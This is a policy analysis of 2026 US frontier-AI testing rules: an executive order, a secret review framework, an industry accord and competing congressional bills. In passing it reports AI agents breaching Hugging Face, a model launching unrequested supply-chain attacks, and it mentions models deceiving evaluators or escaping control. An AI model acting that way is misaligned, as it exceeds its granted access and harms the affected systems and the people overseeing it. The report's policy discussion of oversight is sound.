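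The industry was divided. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that OpenAI supported the order, and Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported that Anthropic did too. Musk's xAI had signed a testing agreement with CAISI 16 days before the cancelled ceremony, so Musk may have objected less to testing than to the length of the review or to what a later government might do with it.

Some objections were practical. A technology industry source asked Axios why the Treasury would have a leading role in finding and fixing software flaws, when other agencies usually do that work. The source also wondered whether giving a model to American officials for 90 days would stop a company from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests.

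### What changed by 2 June

Trump signed the order in private 12 days later. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable differences from the May draft. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, after some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. The draft had named only the director of NIST, who works under the secretary.

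The next table compares both texts with Biden's order on the six choices that any testing rule has to settle.

| Choice | Biden's order, 2023 | Draft of May 2026 | Signed order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Cyber abilities above a threshold | No notable change |
| Dangers | Biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and others | Hacking | Hacking |
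| Tester | The developer, which reports to the government | The government, if the developer agrees | No notable change |
| Time | No fixed review period | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who decides after a bad result | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| A developer that stays out | Breaks a legal duty to report | No penalty | No penalty |

Only the time limit clearly changed between May and June, falling from 90 days to 30. At $2 million a day, the cut could save Heron's developer $120 million, but only if the developer would otherwise have given the government the full 90 days. The draft didn't require it to give any time at all. The cut matters most if officials come to expect developers to give the whole period.

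The executives' calls probably delayed the order and may have helped to shorten the review, but they didn't make the order voluntary, because the draft already was. Earlier lobbying might have done so. Companies and trade groups met officials in late April, but there is little public evidence of what they asked for.

Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, calls the signed order a "minor win" for the technology industry. He thinks Sacks won a delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document anyway.

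### How the signed order works

Section 3 of the White House's text contains the testing rules. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the system in consultation with several other officials.

The agencies' first task is to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests for advanced cyber abilities. The benchmark doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, or a model's tendency to escape control. If Heron could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking, this review wouldn't cover it, though Biden's reporting duty would have.

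The director of the NSA then sets the threshold for a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may not know how close its model is to the threshold. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building would be covered.

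If the answer is yes, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The agencies must agree to protections for the developer's secrets, including measures on cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk that an insider leaks or misuses the model. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The early access is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences before attackers can use the same model. Trump also uses the order to tell Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

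News reports, such as *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), often describe the 30 days as the period before public release, but the limit applies to the period before trusted partners get the model. Suppose Heron's developer gives the model to the government on 1 April and to trusted partners on 1 May. If the partners need two months to fix the flaws Heron finds, the public gets it in July, three months after the government's review began, even though that review stayed within its limit. The order doesn't set a length for the partners' stage, so under its terms the developer can make that stage as short as it likes.

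The order also doesn't specify what should happen if Heron does very well at hacking. It sets no pass mark, lists no required safeguards and imposes no duty to tell the public. It creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials kept Heron for 45 days or leaked its details, the developer would need another law to sue under.

The order doesn't name CAISI, although it lists NIST, which houses CAISI, among the bodies to consult. That June, the Wall Street Journal reported a directive limiting CAISI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The NSA is a sensible choice for testing models' hacking abilities, since breaking into networks is part of its work. But CAISI shares information with the public about what models can do, while the NSA's benchmark is classified, so moving the work there leaves outsiders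 with less to check.

Critics objected to the order for opposite reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that officials could use open-ended orders like this one to gain control over much more than security, including what models output. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order voluntary in form but points out that it sets up significant machinery. Sanders is right that no developer has to take part. Whether Thierer's fear comes true depends on how officials behave in private talks, which the order gives outsiders no way to see.

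### The August framework

The agencies had until 1 August to write the detailed framework. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, but they had no plans to publish it.

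The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, but much less for the rules on who is covered, who gets early access and how officials protect a developer's secrets. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and said the country can't regulate such an important technology with secret, voluntary rules.

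Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, only some employees could use them, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would join the review.

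If that account is right, the review's coverage is poorly matched to the danger. A fixed threshold would cover any model that can break into a well-defended network, whenever it comes out, but the "state of the art" standard rises as the best model improves. A company that releases a model a year from now that hacks as well as today's best might escape the review, although its model would be just as useful to a criminal. Sources in the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Musk's company might not have to submit anything. They also thought developers and the White House could disagree about which models were state of the art.

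Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to public release instead of early versions. That helps reviewers test the safeguards customers will get, but it does little about accidents during development, such as when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

### Open-weight models

The signed order contains no exemption for open-weight models, so the agencies seem to have added one when they wrote the framework. Axios' sources said the framework also states that nothing in it should restrict open models once developers have released them. The exemption changed the coverage more than any revision BGR found between the May draft and the June order.

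Nvidia may have influenced the exemption for open models. The company published its open letter in favour of open weights on 24 July. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the following week, and its staff took part in the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). But Axios doesn't report that Huang asked for the exemption, and officials may have had another reason for it. The best open models were still months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so few of them would have needed the review.

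A later report fits that explanation. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, Wired reported on 12 August that the White House planned to include open models once they reached the level of Mythos and GPT-5.6. Officials expected to make the change in the coming months, but hadn't published a new text or a threshold by 16 August, when iXBT wrote about the plan.

The exemption therefore probably did little harm in August 2026, but it could quickly do much more. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so officials would have to predict when one would reach the frontier and bring open models into the review before then. Even then, participation would be voluntary.

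In September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The secrecy favours large companies, but it hurts some outsiders more than others. A developer whose open models are exempt loses little by not seeing the rules, but a start-up with a strong closed model can't tell whether to plan for a review that its larger rivals have already read about in detail.

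### Which models went through the review

Developers don't have to tell the public whether they took part, CBS News (2026) reported in September, when the framework was still secret. Outsiders therefore can't make a complete list of participants, only a partial one based on what companies and officials have chosen to say.

| Model | What the government did | Part of the August framework? |
|---|---|---|
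| Claude Mythos Preview | Opposed giving it to 70 more organisations | No, this was before the order |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed export controls in June | No |
| GPT-5.6 | Worked with OpenAI before the public launch on 9 July | No, the framework wasn't finished |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Got access before release, by Google's account in July | No, the framework wasn't finished |
| GPT-6 Astra | Received the model for review, by Sam Altman's account | Apparently yes |

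Astra is the clearest case, but even then the public knows only that OpenAI submitted the model. The government hasn't said what its testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The public learned more from UK AISI, which published its own findings on Astra after the release, including the unrequested supply-chain attacks.

In October, Conner still listed it as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI tested Astra before its public release, so the American review evidently didn't prevent British access in that case, though other allies may not get the same treatment.

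Leading developers also may not be entirely free to refuse the review. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping it would be risky, especially if people later raised safety concerns about the model. OpenAI had delayed its latest models while the administration finished the framework, and the industry had seen the government force Fable 5 offline in June.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Huang, according to ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ*. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting, did not sign.

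Each company promised to monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and have a committee of its board review compliance. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, both during training and after release. The monitoring should also prevent models from hacking into systems or getting access that nobody intended to give them.

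The accord goes further in some ways than the June order, which covers only hacking and begins shortly before release. A company that kept these promises would have been watching for the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach. But the accord relies on the companies and auditors they hire, whereas the June order gives government testers a chance to see the model. Trump called the approach "self-policing". To Crowell & Moring's lawyers, the White House appears to have changed direction after ordering government scrutiny in June. Zuckerberg and Musk, who had reportedly helped to stop the May signing, were willing to sign the accord.

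The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most of their communications, which presumably explains CAISI's new name. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials from across the government who will coordinate federal policy. It is due to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators, among others, and to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be around 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

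Administration officials met the six companies again on 3 December to set dates, according to the White House statement that CNA carried. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. The minimum standards for the controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors could therefore start work before the companies have agreed on the standards they will be judged by. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that missed these dates would break a promise to the president but wouldn't violate a testing law.

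## Proposals for a mandatory federal test

Under the voluntary federal review, developers can release a model whatever the tests find. Members of Congress have proposed laws that would change this, and leading AI companies have proposed their own designs. The proposals differ on whether a model must be tested before release. The American AI Security Act would require this, while the FRONTIER Act would let developers release a model without waiting for the test but allow the Commerce Secretary to order it off the market.

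### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Crowell & Moring date the bill to June, probably because it grew out of a draft that the two representatives published that month. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three groups, and larger developers also have the duties of smaller ones.

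| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish test results by the time of release; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years | Hire a licensed verifier |

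A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. To get a licence, an organisation would have to explain how it would assess a developer's safeguards and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The auditors, like those in Illinois, would check only whether a developer followed its framework, while the verifiers would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

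Under the bill, a model is good enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a hypothetical model, Heron, would bring $3 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of doing $200 billion of harm. Its expected harm is $2 billion, so it passes. It would pass even if its developer left out a $10 million filter that would halve the risk and so prevent $1 billion of expected harm. A duty of reasonable care, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, would probably require the filter. The bill's definition doesn't require cheap precautions like this, but the Under Secretary could fix that by requiring them in the regulations.

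Verifiers would report at least every six months but would not have to test a particular model before its release. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the first report might not arrive until early 2029. The Under Secretary would have until 28 August 2027 to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, a growing number of dangerous models could fall outside the bill, and only Congress could correct that.

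The bill's incident-reporting rule is stronger than California's. A developer has to report any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The only exception for tests is when a model deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to provoke deception. So OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach, if the model involved was above the computing threshold.

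### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

The Secretary could act within hours by issuing a provisional order, which would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making new findings. A company that defied an order could face penalties of $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would normally also cover modified copies of the model and new models trained largely on its answers.

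These rules give developers several protections that Anthropic lacked when the government forced Fable 5 offline. The developer gets reasons for the order and can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that the improvised response to such cases, with no due process for the company, was a reason to legislate quickly.

But the hearing takes place inside the department, and the developer can't ask a court to review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse after 45 days, there is never a final order to challenge. The best model usually keeps its lead for about seven weeks, so an official with a grudge could take away nearly all of that time without a court reviewing the order. The developer could still argue in court that the law itself is unconstitutional.

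The bill also bars every federal official, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would restrain officials most when the danger was greatest. It appears to block another export-control letter that cites such a risk, but officials could still send one that cites a smaller danger, such as a jailbreak that helps ordinary hackers.

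### Replacing state laws, or adding to them

The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill would override. States could still regulate how businesses use AI and protect children from it. Rep. Obernolte's office gives the usual reason for pre-emption, that a single national standard avoids a patchwork of state rules.

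In exchange, large developers would face federal rules stricter than California's on audits, incidents and dangerous models. But pre-emption would take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, California would have to stop enforcing its framework rule at once, and nothing would replace it until March 2028. Most companies would probably keep their existing frameworks, but for a year they could break them without penalty.

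The FRONTIER Act would also leave out some companies that California now covers. A company that earns $600 million a year but has spent only $800 million on AI in three years has the main duties under California law. Under the FRONTIER Act, it wouldn't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor, and California couldn't require it to do either.

After the midterm elections, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. The version she summarized on 19 November would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that it would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan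 might go ahead without him.

Her change would fix the timing problem, because California could keep enforcing SB 53 until the federal duties began. It would also remove most of what the industry gains from the bill. A state could again forbid developers from releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, as New York briefly did on paper, and every developer selling there would have to comply. Republicans who supported the July version because it set a single standard have much less reason to support this one.

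### The American AI Security Act

A proposal from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require developers to let the NSA examine a covered model before release, and again before they deployed a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to give the agency information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. Gottheimer says outside testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

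Gottheimer announced the bill on 18 September and formally introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported in September that he had already introduced it.

The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check a model for serious cyber and weapons risks. It knows hacking well, but it would probably need experts from other agencies to judge whether the model's laboratory advice would work.

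Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill does not balance benefits against risks. In practice the NSA's recommendations would be the standard, because a developer generally couldn't deploy a model without carrying them out. The agency could respond to a new danger without waiting for a new law, but it could also ask more of one company than another unless the Commerce Department's regulations set limits. Those regulations would also affect what the bill covers, and companies could lobby over them after the bill passed.

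If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This would stop officials from holding a model back by doing nothing, but Congress could then weaken the law without amending it, by giving the NSA too few staff to meet the deadline. Under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, by contrast, a developer would need a private verifier's approval before release, so slow testing would hurt the developer rather than the public.

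### Other bills

Senator Mark Warner published a framework in July 2026 that includes a SAFE AI Act, separate from the Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy bill of the same name. According to Crowell & Moring, Warner's version would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models. Warner also wrote the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, whose stated purpose is to improve how the government tracks AI incidents and risks.

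The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, covers emergencies after release. It would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but Broadband Breakfast's account suggests it wouldn't have covered that breach. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems the developer doesn't offer to others. It also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so a new model might not be covered for months after launch.

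The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would pause work on models trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that developers couldn't train, modify or fine-tune covered models during the pause, or release new ones. These restrictions would keep an untested model off the market, but read literally, they could also stop a developer from retraining a released model to refuse dangerous requests.

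By contrast, H.R. 9363, a bill before the House Science Committee (2026), would write voluntary testing into law. Developers could sign agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A later president would find it harder to end the government's testing, but developers could still refuse to take part.

### What the companies propose

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind modelled his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The leading AI companies would similarly fund the proposed body.

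FINRA has power because American law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to join it. Hassabis would make participation voluntary at first, so a company that disliked a result could ignore it or leave. The body he proposes could constrain companies only if Congress made membership compulsory. Until then, it would add expertise and money to the voluntary system, but companies would still decide whether to release their models.

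Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In June 2026, he proposed that the agency have a narrow power to block dangerous releases.

In September he added a proposal that doesn't need a law. Outside evaluators would get "ongoing, employee-like access" to each leading company, and Anthropic offered them desks, badges and laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5. Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment for OpenAI. Evaluators with this access could study a model for months, which would solve much of the problem of short testing periods. But they couldn't stop a release, and the company could presumably ask them to leave.

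OpenAI has supported mandatory outside audits since September, but an auditor who finds a problem can't block the model's release unless the law gives someone that power.

### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the bill would work. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. That list leaves out automated research, which Amodei had included in June.

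To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Safety campaigners said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The journalist Shakeel Hashim called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators wouldn't need a licence and the government would find it much harder to block a model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

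The critics are right about blocking. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use similar thresholds for harm, but only the Act keeps a model off the market while the government and the developer argue. The draft would also be weaker than current practice in one respect. Officials took Fable 5 offline within hours, but under the draft they would have to persuade a judge first.

The case for involving a judge is reasonable. Anthropic had just lost two products because of a letter that gave no specific reason, and a court would have asked for one. Federal judges can also issue temporary orders very quickly in an emergency. But even a day's delay is too long for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once it is released. A short emergency block that only a judge could extend would take effect as fast as one under the FRONTIER Act, without the Act's 45 days of unreviewed power.

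Anthropic replied that its wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and told lawmakers it would rewrite that part. This responds to the complaint about state laws, but it wouldn't make a dangerous model any easier to block.

The table compares the proposals that say most about how a review would work.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's leaked draft | Hassabis's body |
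|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | NSA | Registered private evaluators | Industry-funded body |
| Standard | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | NSA's recommendations | Imminent catastrophic risk, for blocking | The body's own |
| Time | Reports at least every six months | 30 days, plus up to 30 | 72 hours to report an imminent risk | Up to 30 days |
| Who can say no | Commerce Secretary | NSA, through its recommendations | A federal judge | Nobody, while it is voluntary |
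| If the tester is late | Release goes ahead | Release may go ahead | Release goes ahead | Release may go ahead |

### A failed biology test on day 25

Suppose Heron's developer gives testers access on 1 April and plans to launch on 1 May. On 25 April, with its safeguards on, Heron guides a tester with no scientific training through the hardest steps of making a dangerous pathogen.

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA has until 30 April to finish its review, which it can extend to 30 May. If it recommends a filter and more training, the developer generally has to complete both before launching Heron. If those fixes take three weeks, Heron comes out in late May. The process is vulnerable to missed paperwork. If the NSA's experts want to repeat the test, their report is late and nobody asks for the extension, Heron can launch on 1 May even though the government knows that it failed.

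The FRONTIER Act has no 30-day clock, so suppose the developer has agreed to let its verifier test during the same weeks. The verifier has to decide whether the failure is an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", which could well cover a model five days from launch, even if no known terrorist plans to use it. If the verifier decides on 25 April that the risk is imminent, it has to tell the Commerce Secretary by 28 April.

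If the Secretary issues a provisional order on 29 April, Heron stays off the market until 13 June at the latest. A final order issued that day could extend the delay to 11 September. But the Secretary doesn't have to act, and without an order Heron can be released on 1 May.

Heron is also released if the verifier thinks the failure is serious but not an imminent catastrophe. The verifier then has seven days to send a supplemental report, so the report could arrive on 2 May, the day after the launch. The developer has another week to describe its fixes, and the verifier has a week after that to judge them, while customers could be using Heron throughout.

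Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator also has 72 hours to warn the department. If it uses all that time, government lawyers have three days before launch to prepare a petition, explain a biology test to a judge and get an order. They might manage it if the evidence is clear, but if the judge wants to hear from the developer's experts first, Heron could launch on time.

Only the American AI Security Act keeps Heron from being released while officials decide. Under the other two designs, someone has to act before 1 May to stop the release. This matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in biology, because officials are then least likely to act quickly.

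### Who chooses and pays the tester

Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, developers hire the verifiers who check them. Suppose a verifier charges Heron's developer $5 million a year, and a harsh report would delay a launch by 30 days and cost the developer $60 million. The developer would prefer a lenient verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient to keep the contract.

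Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result, and the FRONTIER Act does the same for auditors. The developer therefore can't pay a bonus for a good report, but it can still hire someone else the next year. Few companies are likely to meet the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion and $10 billion thresholds, so a verifier that lost one of these companies as a client might lose much of its income.

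Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, thinks a competitive market of verifiers would improve its methods faster than lawmakers could rewrite a statute. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that if auditors need no licence, as in Anthropic's draft, they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Competition can have either effect, but because the auditor's customer is the company being examined, leniency is more likely unless something else punishes it.

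Under the FRONTIER Act, the main penalty for a verifier is losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a proper fix. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. Verifiers must also disclose their funding and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for a softer version first. The Under Secretary can order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings.

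The bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. A hospital that lost $40 million because a verifier was careless could recover nothing from the verifier. Fathom wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, but under this bill they would answer mostly to the official who licenses them. The immunity may be necessary to attract anyone to the job, since no small firm could pay for a $1 billion disaster. A cap on damages would have limited that risk while still giving verifiers a financial reason to be careful.

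The simplest remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. The government could charge each large developer a fee, assign it a licensed verifier and change the verifier every few years. The FRONTIER Act already has the Commerce Department collect fees to run its register of developers, so Congress could extend that arrangement. Hassabis's body would also pool the companies' money, so it would depend less on any one of them, though not on the industry as a whole.

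Government testers don't need the developers' fees, but they have their own conflicts of interest. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it might see a strong hacking model partly as a useful tool. Evaluators stationed inside companies, as in the SAFE AI Act from Beyer and colleagues, may hope to work for those companies. A second tester with the right to repeat the work would help with all these conflicts.

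### Where the bills stand

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals.

| Proposal | Latest known step |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Referred to the House Energy and Commerce and Science committees on 23 July |
| Trahan's rewrite | Summary on 19 November; no bill text a week later |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced on 10 November; referred to Energy and Commerce and Intelligence |
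| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Outline released in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Introduced on 23 July; in the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | Introduced on 23 and 24 September; in committee in both houses |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced; the company promised revisions in October |

The FRONTIER Act had gained 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants his kill switch bill passed before then. He is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let states go further, and he joins the House Democratic leadership in January.
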